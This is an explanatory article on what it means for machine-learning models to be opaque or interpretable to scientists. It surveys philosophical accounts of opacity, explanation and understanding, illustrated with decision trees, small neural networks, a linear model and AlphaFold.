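# What It Means for a Machine-Learning Model to Be Interpretable to Scientists

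## Machine-learning models and the ways they are opaque

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which people fit a program to data instead of writing out its rules by hand. Scientists use such programs to search for planets around other stars, sort particle collisions, predict how proteins fold and diagnose skin cancer. Many of these programs predict very well, but often nobody, including the people who built them, can follow how they reach a given prediction. Computer scientists call a program interpretable, roughly, to the degree that people can understand it. Philosophers of science have adopted the word and ask what such understanding amounts to, whether simplicity produces it, and whether scientists need it before they can learn anything about nature from the program. Much of their disagreement is about which part of a machine-learning system is hard to understand, and for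 whom, so the parts need names first.

### From labelled data to a predictor function

Most of the models in this debate come from supervised learning. Suppose an ecologist has surveyed 2,000 ponds and recorded each one's depth and altitude, whether fish live in it, whether it dries out in summer, and whether a certain frog breeds there. The last entry is the label, the right answer for that pond. A computer searches for a rule that uses the other four entries to return the right label as often as possible. That rule is the model, and the mapping it computes from every possible input x to an output f(x) is its predictor function. Programmers fix the predictions of an older kind of program themselves, but in machine learning, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) put it in *Philosophy of science at sea*, they specify only how the program learns to make predictions.

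The search adjusts numbers inside the model called parameters. Here θ stands for the full list of parameter values, and L(θ) for the model's average error on the labelled examples with those values. The aim of training is to make L(θ) small. The usual method for neural networks is gradient descent, in which the computer finds the direction in which L rises fastest, moves the parameters a little the opposite way, and repeats. In symbols, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in the direction of steepest rise and η is a small step size.

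A low error on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough parameters can store the answers. Researchers therefore hold back some labelled cases, say 400 of the ponds, and test the trained model on those. Success on this test is evidence that the model works on similar cases, but not that it works on different ones. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) discusses a network that climate scientists trained on the output of a physical model of the atmosphere. The network was highly accurate on its test set but broke down when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvin, beyond the temperatures in its training data.

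One kind of model, the decision tree, is a chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in "leaves", each with a prediction. The ecologist's tree might start with whether the pond dries out in summer. If it does, the next test is altitude, and the prediction is "no frogs" above 1,500 metres and "frogs" below. If the pond holds water all year, the next test is whether it has fish. If it has none, the prediction is "frogs"; if it has fish, the prediction is "no frogs" for ponds deeper than two metres and "frogs" for shallower ones. The tree has four tests and five leaves, and each pond goes through at most three of the tests.

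A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network small enough to write on one line has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two units in between:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

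The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Anyone can check this. For example, the inputs 1 and 0 give 1 − 0 = 1, and the inputs 1 and 1 give 2 − 2 = 0. This network has nine parameters, including the weights of 1 and the constants of 0 that the formula omits. A typical machine-learning model has millions of weights, according to Buijsman and Durán, and the largest have trillions.

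### What there is to understand

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes sorting kinds of interpretability by which part of machine learning people want to explain and which part they use to explain it. Most of this sorting relies on three distinctions.

Understanding a model is different from understanding something with it. The ecologist may understand every branch of the pond tree without knowing why the frog avoids high ponds that dry out. The ecologist then understands the model but not its target phenomenon, the part of the world the model is meant to be about. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) draws the same distinction for computer simulations, between understanding a simulation and understanding something via it. *Two Types of Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Ray 2022) distinguishes causes among the features a model uses to predict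 from causes in the world that make those features useful for predicting.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. Someone can understand either one without understanding the other. Gradient descent can be written in one line and a student can learn it in an afternoon, but the network it produces may be too complex for anyone to understand. A visitor can also read the pond tree without knowing how a computer arrived at 1,500 metres.

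Finally, the function a model computes is distinct from its inner workings. Here is another tiny network:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

This network gives the same outputs as the earlier one on all four possible inputs, so the two have the same predictor function, but they compute it differently. The earlier one adds the inputs and corrects for the case where both are 1, while this one takes differences. Someone who could only feed in inputs and read off outputs could not tell the two apart. Whether that matters depends on what the person wants to understand, and several later disputes are essentially about this question.

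Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is so, which requires an explanation. Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a whole subject are related, and Beisbart and Räz note that it may not require any explanation. A how-possibly explanation describes a way something could come about, while a how-actually explanation describes how it did. For example, in the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 checkerboard model, mild preferences for similar neighbours are enough to separate two groups. The model shows how a city could become segregated, but not whether any actual city became segregated that way.

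### Opacity as missing knowledge

The philosophical discussion of opacity began with computer simulations. In a simulation, scientists already have equations for how a system changes, often ones that nobody can solve on paper, and a computer approximates the solution step by step, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes. For example, HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, takes about seven million half-hour steps to simulate 400 years, and each step involves a great many calculations.

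The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who drew attention to the problem, had such cases in mind. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know, at t, some epistemically relevant element of the process. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) Opacity can therefore change over time. The pond tree is opaque to a colleague who has not seen it on Monday, but becomes transparent once they spend two minutes reading it on Tuesday.

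A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. Humphreys puts simulations in this class because no human being can examine and justify every computation in one. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, works out how essential opacity relates to plain opacity. Plain opacity depends on what an agent knows at the moment and can disappear, while essential opacity depends on the agent's capacities and sets a minimum. Above that minimum, opacity varies by degree, because two scientists can know different amounts about the same process, and one scientist can learn more about it over time.

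Opacity in this sense is therefore a relation between a process and a person. Facchini and Termine report, however, that most researchers who work on explaining AI systems treat opacity as an intrinsic property of the system, a by-product of its complexity. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds that writers shift between discussing properties of the system and discussing the situation of the people who face it. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, still applies the relational idea to large language models, describing "Humphreys opacity" as the inability of a responsible decision-maker to inspect, in good time, the steps that lead from a known input to a useful output.

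Deep networks are plainly opaque, because the calculations in training, and those that lead from one photograph to one diagnosis, are too many for anyone to follow in a reasonable time. Even the pond tree is partly opaque. A person can read the trained tree in two minutes, but cannot follow its training so easily. To choose the thresholds, the computer compared a large number of possible splits across some 1,600 ponds, and nobody will repeat that by hand.

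The word "relevant" makes this definition vulnerable. Beisbart argues that it creates a dilemma, because a computation can be divided into elements in many ways. If the elements are large, such as the state of the simulated climate at the end of each year, they are clearly relevant, but there are few of them and scientists can look them up in the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are small, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant to anything. Durán and Formanek (2018), who also think that a reliable enough method can justify belief without being transparent, try to repair the definition by treating a simulation as a long argument, which is opaque if people cannot survey and check its steps. This avoids the dilemma, because no human can check the whole computation by hand, however it is divided. But Beisbart thinks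 it also reduces opacity to what modellers have long called verification, which means showing that a program solves its equations correctly.

### Opacity as missing understanding

Beisbart's main objection to both definitions is a thought experiment. A super-scientist, Susan, knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that at one step the variable v exceeds 1, and that a step earlier v exceeded 0.8 while two other variables exceeded 0.1. She may still not see that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, and may not know what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone wrong. The older definitions don't account for the possibility that she knows every step without grasping how the steps are connected.

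Beisbart starts from the dictionary meaning of opacity and defines it as a disposition to resist epistemic access, which includes both knowledge and understanding. More precisely, a use of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set up the method and just applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcome arose. Opacity in this sense is a matter of degree, and the definition applies to experiments and machine learning as much as to simulations.

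One run of the climate model HadCM3 projected that average sea level would rise 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know why the model gave this result without much difficulty, because they know the starting conditions and the equations, and tests give them good grounds to think that the program solves the equations well enough. Understanding why is harder, because, as Beisbart argues, drawing on the philosopher Alison Hills, a person who understands why something happened can also reason about similar cases. Here that would mean inferring both how a different treatment of clouds would change the 0.44 metres and what change in the setup would have given 0.32 metres instead. Climate scientists cannot do this in their heads or on paper, so HadCM3 is opaque even though its makers wrote down every equation in it.

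Scientists could change the clouds in a climate simulation and run it again. Beisbart answers that such runs take a lot of computing time, and that practice with them mostly teaches scientists whether a quantity will go up or down, seldom by how much. His point about computing time is weaker for deep networks. A trained image classifier usually returns its prediction in a fraction of a second, so a dermatologist could test thousands of altered photographs in an hour. But a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers, and thousands of input-output pairs would still fall far short of giving the dermatologist a sense of which changes matter. Fast reruns make a network somewhat less opaque, but most of the opacity remains.

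Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, starts from working scientists' complaints, for instance that they struggle to predict what a model will output, and treats these complaints as symptoms. Some forms of machine learning are opaque in Humphreys's older sense, which explains some of the symptoms. Another cause is that researchers lack informative descriptions of their models at a higher level than individual units. Beisbart leaves open whether "opacity" should refer to all these difficulties or to one central cause.

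### Three places to look

Creel's analysis comes from a practical need. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register about 600 million collision events a second, and software discards all but 100 of them. Physicists have considered using deep learning to make that choice, and some of them, who want to be able to check what is discarded, have called the prospect "a nightmare". Creel considers only the opacity that skilled people with full access still face, not opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training. She distinguishes three things that such people may or may not know.

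Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Knowing the equations behind a model does not guarantee this knowledge. Climate models, for example, grow over decades as teams add parts for ice, clouds or vegetation. Programmers also add kludges, which are local fixes that make the whole model run but have no theoretical basis, and enough of them can change the algorithm.

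Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Scientists can lack it even when they know what the code is supposed to calculate. For example, when cosmologists implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results, they found previously unknown coding errors.

Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run of a program, including the machine and data used. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the computers of telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons, and studying the algorithm or code would not reveal these errors. Bad data can also make a run go wrong. If a field assistant enters a pond's depth in feet instead of the expected unit, the five-leaf tree will give a wrong answer, and inspecting the printed tree will not reveal the mistake.

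Creel argues that each form of transparency can occur without the others, and deep networks are the most striking example. Given the weights and an image, a patient person could trace the response of every unit in a fairly small network, layer by layer, to the final classification, but would still not know why the network classifies successfully or how much each unit contributed. Like Susan, this person has followed every step of an algorithm that remains, in Creel's terms, functionally opaque to them.

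### Not knowing how, and not knowing what

The philosopher of science Florian Boge distinguishes two ways a neural network can be opaque. How-opacity is ignorance of how training shapes the function the network computes and how the network carries it out. Boge regards it as continuous with the opacity of simulations. What-opacity is ignorance of what the network has picked up from the data that lets it succeed. For image classifiers, Beisbart and Räz summarise this as ignorance of which features drive the classification.

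Boge argues that these problems are separate because researchers can work on one while ignoring the other. For example, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured how much information each layer of a network carried about the input and the desired output during training. They found two phases, one in which the layers gained information about the output and one in which they lost information about the input. Later work showed that this finding depends heavily on which activation function the units use, but that hardly matters for Boge's argument. The data were dots on a sphere that could have represented anything, so the study addressed only the "how" problem.

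Chang and colleagues (2018) did the reverse. They simulated collisions involving a hypothetical new particle and trained networks to tell them from ordinary ones. Then they reweighted the data to erase the information about one physical quantity at a time, and measured how far performance fell. In one version of the physics, the network could no longer tell the collisions apart once the particle's mass was erased. In another, it still did somewhat better than chance until the researchers also erased a quantity related to the angles at which the particles flew apart. The physicists learned what the network relied on without examining its internal workings. But they could do this because they had simulated the data and already had a list of quantities worth erasing, and physicists searching for something new in real data may not have such a list.

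Boge holds that simulations have no counterpart to what-opacity, because their developers begin by describing the target and put variables such as temperature and pressure into the program themselves. A network's designers begin with data and have to work out afterwards how the result relates to the world. In later work, Boge calls the gap that can open between scientific success and human understanding the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after the horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its trainer's cues. Unlike the horse's success, a network's may be genuine, and people may lack the concepts to follow it.

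Scientists can also lack the concepts to interpret a model's output. In unsupervised learning, the computer groups unlabeled data by whatever regularities it finds. Suppose astronomers run such a program on the light of a million stars, and one of the 40 resulting groups matches no known type of star. It might be a new type of star or the result of a fault in the telescope. To decide, the astronomers need a theory of stars, but they ran the program in the hope of improving that theory. Kieval (2022), in *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity*, calls this problem semantic opacity. It occurs when the knowledge needed to translate an unsupervised model's output into scientific concepts depends on theoretical assumptions about the domain the model is supposed to illuminate. Kieval expects it mostly in exploratory work, where theory gives little guidance, and argues that the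 usual techniques for explaining AI systems are ill suited to it.

### What publishing the parameters would change

People who worry about black boxes often ask for openness, and a laboratory can release a network's code and all its weights. This ends secrecy, a kind of opacity that Creel set aside along with users' lack of training. The table applies the other notions of opacity to the five-leaf tree, a long climate simulation, a deep network trained on labelled photographs of skin lesions, and the same network after its code and weights are released.

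| Kind of opacity | Five-leaf tree | Climate simulation | Deep network | Network after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some relevant step unknown | None once read | Yes | Yes | Any one step can be looked up, never all of them |
| Steps beyond human capacity (essential) | No | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| Functional | No | Partly, through kludges | Yes | Unchanged |
| Structural | No | Partly, through size | Yes | Reduced, most of all in small networks |
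| Run | Possible | Possible | Possible | Remains without records of data and hardware |
| How it works | No | Yes, through complexity | Yes | Slightly reduced |
| What it has picked up | No | No, on Boge's view | Yes | Unchanged until someone runs tests |
| Hard to understand why this outcome arose | Barely | Severe | Severe | Somewhat reduced, since anyone can try variations |
| Semantic | No | No | No, given human labels | Nothing to remove |

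The entries for the tree apply to the trained tree and someone who has access to it. They also depend on the tree's size and inputs. Beisbart and Räz say decision trees are transparent "at least for small trees", and no one could survey a tree with 50,000 leaves. A five-leaf tree would be easy to trace even if its tests referred to "measurement 212" instead of depth or fish, but an ecologist would learn nothing from it.

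The effect of publishing a network's parameters depends just as much on its size. Publication removes practically all the opacity of the nine-parameter network above, because a reader can list all four cases, see why each comes out as it does, and work out what a changed weight would do. If a network has a hundred million weights, publication makes them available, but there are still too many to take in. Beisbart and Räz observe that even scientists who have the parameters cannot easily match the activity of the units to features they recognise in the data, because the interactions among the units are so complex.

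The climate simulation shows that this opacity also occurs outside machine learning. Its makers know the equations and can read the code, but they still have to run it again to find out how a change in the clouds would affect the sea. They do know what the variables stand for. In the lesion network, dermatologists supplied the concept behind the final label, "melanoma", but everything the network computes between the pixels and the label is unnamed. If the same researchers left out the labels and let a network sort the lesions into groups, the groups would lack names too, and releasing the weights would not supply them.

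## Rival definitions of interpretability

Whether publishing a network's weights makes it interpretable depends partly on what "interpretable" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that computer scientists often called models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. Philosophers and physicists have since proposed conflicting definitions, so the same model can be interpretable under one definition but not under another.

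Three models bring out the conflicts. One is the ecologist's five-leaf tree. Another is a linear model that predicts the yield of a wheat variety from the activity of 500 genes. It multiplies each activity xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

y = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀₀x₅₀₀

The last is AlphaFold, a deep neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind released the code and weights of the 2021 version.

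### Transparency and post-hoc interpretability

Lipton divides ideas about interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from the model after training.

The strictest kind of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The five-leaf tree is simulatable, and so is a neural network with nine parameters. The linear model is not, by most people's standards, because its 500 multiplications and 500 additions would take nearly three hours at ten seconds each. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are inherently interpretable, since large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

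"Large" can describe a model's total size or the work each prediction takes, and Lipton allows for a version of simulatability based on either. A balanced tree with 50,000 leaves needs at most 16 tests to reach a prediction for any pond, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536. Anyone could work through one of those predictions, even though nobody could survey the whole tree.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the linear model, w₁₇ is how much the predicted yield rises when the activity of gene 17 rises by one unit and nothing else changes. The model is decomposable if its inputs are known genes, but not if they are anonymous measurements.

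Lipton warns that such weights can be fragile, and gives the example of flu and vaccination. Suppose 800 of 1,000 older people and 200 of 1,000 younger people have had the vaccine. Among the older people, 12% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the younger people, the figures are 3% and 5%. The vaccinated catch flu less often in both groups, but overall 10.2% of them catch it, against 8% of the unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are older. A linear model with vaccination as its only variable gives it a weight of +0.022. Adding age changes the weight to −0.05. Both weights have a plain meaning, but a reader who doesn't know that age is missing will misread the first model's positive weight.

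Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians know the shape of the error surface and can prove that training reaches a unique best solution, provided there are enough examples and no variable duplicates the others. Nobody can give such a guarantee for a deep network on a new problem. In 2024, Räz still listed why gradient descent finds such good solutions for deep networks as an open question.

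The linear model therefore has algorithmic transparency but not simulatability. Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which makes them lose decomposability too. Deep networks usually work on raw inputs, whose meaning is clear.

Post-hoc methods include explanations in words, pictures of what a network has learned, and lists of similar cases. For example, a program that calls a tumour malignant might show the doctor similar tumours. Lipton notes that human decisions are interpretable only in this way, since people give reasons without revealing how their brains work. Such explanations can be plausible but wrong. In one project, researchers used human players' explanations to train a second model to put a game-playing program's strategies into words. The second model's explanations could sound right without describing what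 the program did.

### Understanding operations or extracting knowledge

Beisbart and Räz compare two definitions of interpretability from computer science. The definition by Gilpin and colleagues (2018) requires a description of a system's internals that people can understand. Murdoch and colleagues (2019) instead require that people extract relevant knowledge from a model about relationships in the data or learned by the model.

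Scientists can gain relevant knowledge from a model without following its operations, and the reverse is also possible. The physicists who erased one quantity at a time from simulated particle collisions learned what their network relied on without examining its internals, and this counts as knowledge in Murdoch's sense. Anyone can follow the operations of the tree that tests "measurement 212", but it gives an ecologist no relevant knowledge.

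Knowing the relationships in a dataset may also not be enough to understand the world. Lipton describes a model from Caruana and colleagues (2015) that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The relationship was in the data because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. A doctor who learned of it from the model would have been wrong to conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

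### Explanations that nobody can follow

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) distinguish explanation, understanding and interpretation, which other writers often conflate. Their argument has six steps.

1. Whether something counts as an explanation depends on how the explaining part is connected to the thing explained.
2. Added complexity does not break that connection.
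3. The outputs of neural networks have explanations of this kind.
4. Even very complex networks are therefore explainable.
5. Understanding also depends on the person, and complexity can prevent it.
6. What people lack, then, is an explanation they can understand, and interpretation is the way to get one.

The first step draws on four philosophical accounts of scientific explanation. In Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account, scientists explain an event by deducing it from premises that include a law of nature. In his inductive-statistical account, they instead show that a statistical law makes the event probable. Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account requires them to identify the causal processes and interactions that led to the event. The "new mechanists" hold that an explanation describes the parts and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon.

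To support the second step, Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a steel ball that rolls across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. A physicist could replace this law with several more detailed ones that jointly imply it, and add the friction and the magnet's distance from the ball. The explanation would be harder to understand, but the movement would still follow from the premises. Erasmus and colleagues argue that the other three accounts tolerate complexity in the same way.

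Their example for the third step is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. A deductive explanation of one classification would list every weight, every input value and the rule that assigns an image to its most probable category. The classification follows from these premises, but no radiologist could comprehend them all.

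Interpretation, for Erasmus and colleagues, is something people do to an explanation in order to produce a more understandable one. This small network shows how it works:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Someone can explain a small network's outputs by listing its weights and working through both units. A clearer explanation is that the network returns the distance between its inputs, |x₁ − x₂|. Because the two descriptions are equivalent, the second is an interpretation by isomorphism. For a person who cares only about cases where x₁ is larger, y = x₁ − x₂ is enough. That interpretation is local, because it explains only a subset of the outputs. With large networks, people usually have to accept an approximation.

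If the argument works, accuracy does not trade off against explainability. The most accurate networks would be as explainable as any others, but fewer people would understand the explanations because the networks are more complex.

### Whether a list of weights explains anything

Prasetya's *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* applies Philip Kitcher's account of explanation, an alternative to those of Hempel, Salmon and the new mechanists. Kitcher holds that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, yield the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides. Kitcher also requires the patterns to strictly limit what can fill their gaps. The breast-density network meets that requirement, since only numbers taken from the image can go into its input slots. But its conclusions cover only breast density, and it needs a premise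 for every weight. Prasetya concludes that the network gives no unifying explanation, and that on Kitcher's account complexity does count against explainability.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation from a less unified set of arguments is a worse explanation but still an explanation. They add that unification is a quality of whole theories, and that AI research is somewhat unified. For instance, the network design behind the breast-density classifier also sorts everyday photographs into more than 1,000 categories. Their main reply depends on a generous reading of Kitcher. His talk of a single "explanatory store" suggests that an argument explains only when it belongs to the set that unifies science best. If so, a list of millions of weights explains nothing.

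Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI* (explainable AI), attacks the claim on the original four accounts. If "explanation" means whatever states and processes produced an output, known or unknown, then every output trivially has one. If it means a true account that someone could write down, Páez thinks the claim is false. Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights states particular facts about one model. Páez also argues that nobody could check such an account, because people have no direct access to the hidden layers and many different parameter settings would predict equally well.

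Erasmus and colleagues cannot settle for the trivial reading, because they themselves say that people who call for explainable AI want explanations that scientists can give. Páez's point about generality is therefore serious. The point about checking is weaker, since anyone can read the weights of a published network. Other weights might have fitted the data equally well, but the published ones are those the network uses.

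Räz doubts that fitting Hempel's account would prove much, because philosophers have long known of poor explanations that fit it. Erasmus and colleagues partly concede this point. They think that adding an irrelevant claim about "hexed" salt to an explanation of why salt dissolves makes the explanation worse, but that it is still an explanation.

Beisbart and Räz object that Erasmus and colleagues' vocabulary is "rather stipulative". If networks had been explainable all along, computer scientists would not be working so hard to make them explainable. These researchers also usually start with a model they do not understand, rather than an explanation they want to clarify. Erasmus and colleagues are free to stipulate a usage, and theirs draws useful distinctions. But it does not follow that a computer scientist who calls a network unexplainable is mistaken, because the computer scientist probably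 means that nobody understands it.

### Definitions by understanding

Beisbart and Räz would rather treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding. They suggest objectual understanding, the grasp of how the parts of a subject relate to one another, because it includes answers to many kinds of question besides "why". Maya Krishnan goes further and questions whether the notion of interpretability is needed at all. Páez argues that the field's many methods share no concept of explanation, only the aim of helping people understand, and would therefore replace "explainable AI" with "understandable AI".

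These proposals are not very informative without a definition of understanding. Páez ties understanding to successful use. In an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student may know that carbon dioxide causes global warming, but does not understand the warming without grasping how the greenhouse effect links the two. In the same way, people understand a model to the degree that they can repair it, improve it, say what would change its output, or even game it.

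This definition has the advantage that researchers can test whether a system meets it. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) asked people to name the factor that had determined a system's advice, and then to predict its advice in new situations. Rules that explained the advice made people better at naming the factor but not at predicting. Examples of how a different input would have changed the advice helped with neither task. By Páez's standard, the people who saw the rules gained only a little understanding of the system.

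Defining interpretability in terms of understanding also makes it relative to a person. An engineer may understand a network that a radiologist does not, and a method that satisfies one may be useless to the other. Beisbart and Räz accept this but deny that it makes interpretability subjective. Although people care about different aspects of a model, whether a method has dealt with a given aspect is still a matter of fact.

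### Sorting the questions

The philosopher Carlos Zednik uses three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr to sort the questions that understanding may involve. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the machinery this happens. For the pond tree, "what" refers to the mapping from a pond's entries to a prediction, and "why" to the facts about frogs and ponds that make the mapping a good one. "How" refers to the sequence of tests, and "where" to the places in the computer's memory that hold the thresholds. Beisbart and Räz report that Zednik expects a model's creators to ask mostly how it works, and people affected by its decisions to ask why.

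Räz's typology is finer because it also specifies what explains. It has five main parts: the system in the world (S), the dataset (D), the predictor function (F), the trained model (M) and the optimisation procedure (O). An arrow points from what explains to what needs explaining. In the type M → ŷ, the trained model explains a single prediction ŷ. A map of the pixels that mattered most is meant to give this kind of explanation. In the type {M, O} → F, the model and its training explain how the predictor function behaves. If researchers can only feed new data D′ into a model and watch the outputs, they are limited to {D′, F} → F. When scientists use a model to understand nature, S or D is on the right of the arrow, and at least one of F, M and O is on the left.

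In this notation, Gilpin's definition has M on the right. Murdoch's has F on the right for relationships the model has learned, and D for relationships in the data. Patients who want to know why they received a certain prediction may not want M explained, but the best explanation of their prediction may still need M on the left. The common claim that these patients have no interest in a model's inner workings is therefore mistaken.

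A type narrows the choice of explanations but doesn't determine it. Asking why a pond got the prediction "no frogs" could mean asking why it did not get "frogs", or why the ecologist used this decision tree instead of another model that would have predicted frogs. Räz points out that someone who asks for the smallest change that would flip a prediction takes the model for granted, and the choice of model may be what needs defending.

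### Structure and scientific content

Physicists have a further reason to separate interpretability from explainability, since they want to connect models with established theory. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, treat machine-learning models as different from traditional ones only in size. They define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to map that interpretation onto existing knowledge of the subject.

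Interpretability in this sense requires access, documentation and the possibility of retraining the model. Even a five-leaf decision tree would be uninterpretable if a company kept it secret. Interpretability hardly depends on the data, however. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1 instead of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, because anyone could still see how the force depends on mass and distance.

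Erasmus and colleagues start from an explanation and interpret it to make it clearer, whereas the physicists first interpret a model and then explain it. A sentence such as "the network is explainable but not interpretable" therefore describes an ordinary situation in Erasmus and colleagues' vocabulary but an impossible one in the physicists'.

Gambhir and colleagues consider all four combinations of interpretable and explainable. Newtonian gravity and general relativity are both interpretable and explainable, and they think some shallow decision trees and simple linear models are too. Other models are interpretable but not explainable. For example, astronomers fit simple formulas to simulations to describe the density of the dark matter clouds around galaxies. They know how each parameter changes the density curve, but not why the curve has that shape.

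They hold that a model must be interpretable to be explainable, because people must identify some component or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to theory. They consider two apparent exceptions. One is a calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force that involves nearly impossible integrals. Physicists can still identify how the result varies with the strength of the force, and they explain this partial interpretation. The other is a fast network that imitates a slower simulation. Nobody can follow its inner workings, but physicists can test how it responds to noise and extreme cases, and relate its failures to the physics it imitates.

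The argument shows that explainability requires some interpretability, but the definition already guarantees this by referring to a model "that we have interpreted". The argument does not show that the two increase together. Gambhir and colleagues themselves write that a network that stands in for a simulation needs little interpretability but a great deal of explainability. A model can therefore be explainable but not interpretable, unless "not interpretable" means not interpretable at all.

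They say that models that are neither interpretable nor explainable have a questionable role in science, and give as examples companies' closed language models and, outside physics, AlphaFold. But they add in a footnote that AlphaFold's design relies on the fact that parts of a protein that lie close together have correlated mutation histories, which biologists can use to explain its predictions. They also say that even discussing these mechanisms required interpreting AlphaFold's structure. By their own standard, then, AlphaFold is partly interpretable and partly explainable.

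### Verdicts on three models

The table applies the definitions to the three models, assuming that users have full access and know what the inputs stand for.

| Definition | Five-leaf tree | 500-variable linear model | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Yes | No, about 1,000 steps | No |
| Decomposable | Yes | Yes | Inputs only |
| Algorithmically transparent | Partly, since the procedure is simple but may miss the best tree | Yes, with enough data | No |
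| Open to post-hoc interpretation | Yes, but it adds little | Yes | Yes, with a risk of error |
| Understandable operations (Gilpin) | Yes | Yes, the same step 500 times | In outline |
| Source of knowledge about relationships (Murdoch) | Yes | Yes, with care over related genes | As far as tests reveal it |
| Has an explanation, however complex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation can be made more understandable | Already understandable | Yes, for example by dropping tiny weights | For some parts and predictions |
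| People can use it and foresee its behaviour | Yes | For changes to a few genes | To a limited degree |
| Interpretable structure (physicists) | Yes | Mostly | Barely |
| Explainable content (physicists) | If the tests fit what is known about frogs | For genes with known roles | Partly, through mutation histories |

Under Zednik's and Räz's schemes, a model can be interpretable in some respects and not in others. Biologists can say what AlphaFold does, and in part why it can succeed, but not in detail how. They can change a protein's sequence and compare the predicted shapes, which gives an explanation of type {D′, F} → F. Only the tree and the linear model readily allow explanations of type M → F, which go from a model's workings to its overall behaviour.

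The definitions split most evenly over whether the linear model is interpretable. It is too long to pass the test of simulatability, but someone who understands one multiplication and one addition understands every operation in it. AlphaFold counts as interpretable without qualification only on the view that any deduction from the weights is an explanation, a view Páez rejects.

Removing the gene names from the linear model would not change its arithmetic. The model would be as simulatable and algorithmically transparent as before, and each prediction could still be deduced from the weights. But the model would no longer be decomposable, and nobody could learn from it which genes are associated with high yield or compare its weights with what plant biologists already know.

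## Whether interpretability is a goal in its own right

A seed company that only wants accurate forecasts doesn't need to know the names of the 500 genes in its linear model, but without those names the model would be nearly useless to a plant biologist looking for genes to study. Perhaps people only ever want interpretability for what it helps them do. Krishnan (2020) argues roughly this in *Against Interpretability*, and doubts that machine learning has a "black box problem" of the kind most people describe.

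### The argument against interpretability

Krishnan's argument has three premises.

1. "Interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms.
2. In many cases, people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a prediction or preventing discrimination.
3. People can state these ends, and work towards them, without interpreting an algorithm.

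Krishnan concludes that people who call for interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem, which keeps people from looking for other solutions. Krishnan recommends that, where possible, people instead discuss the goals interpretability is meant to serve.

The disagreement over whether the 500-gene model is interpretable supports the complaint about meaning, but a word with several meanings can be precise in each of them. Researchers can time how long a person takes to work through a prediction, for example, or test whether people who have studied a model can predict its outputs. Durán (2025) points out in *Beyond transparency* that "health" can also mean different things. It can refer to normal biological measurements or to what a community values, and a community that considers blood transfusions harmful will count anyone who has had one as unhealthy. Doctors still pursue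 health and can say which sense they mean. Researchers who want interpretable models can do the same.

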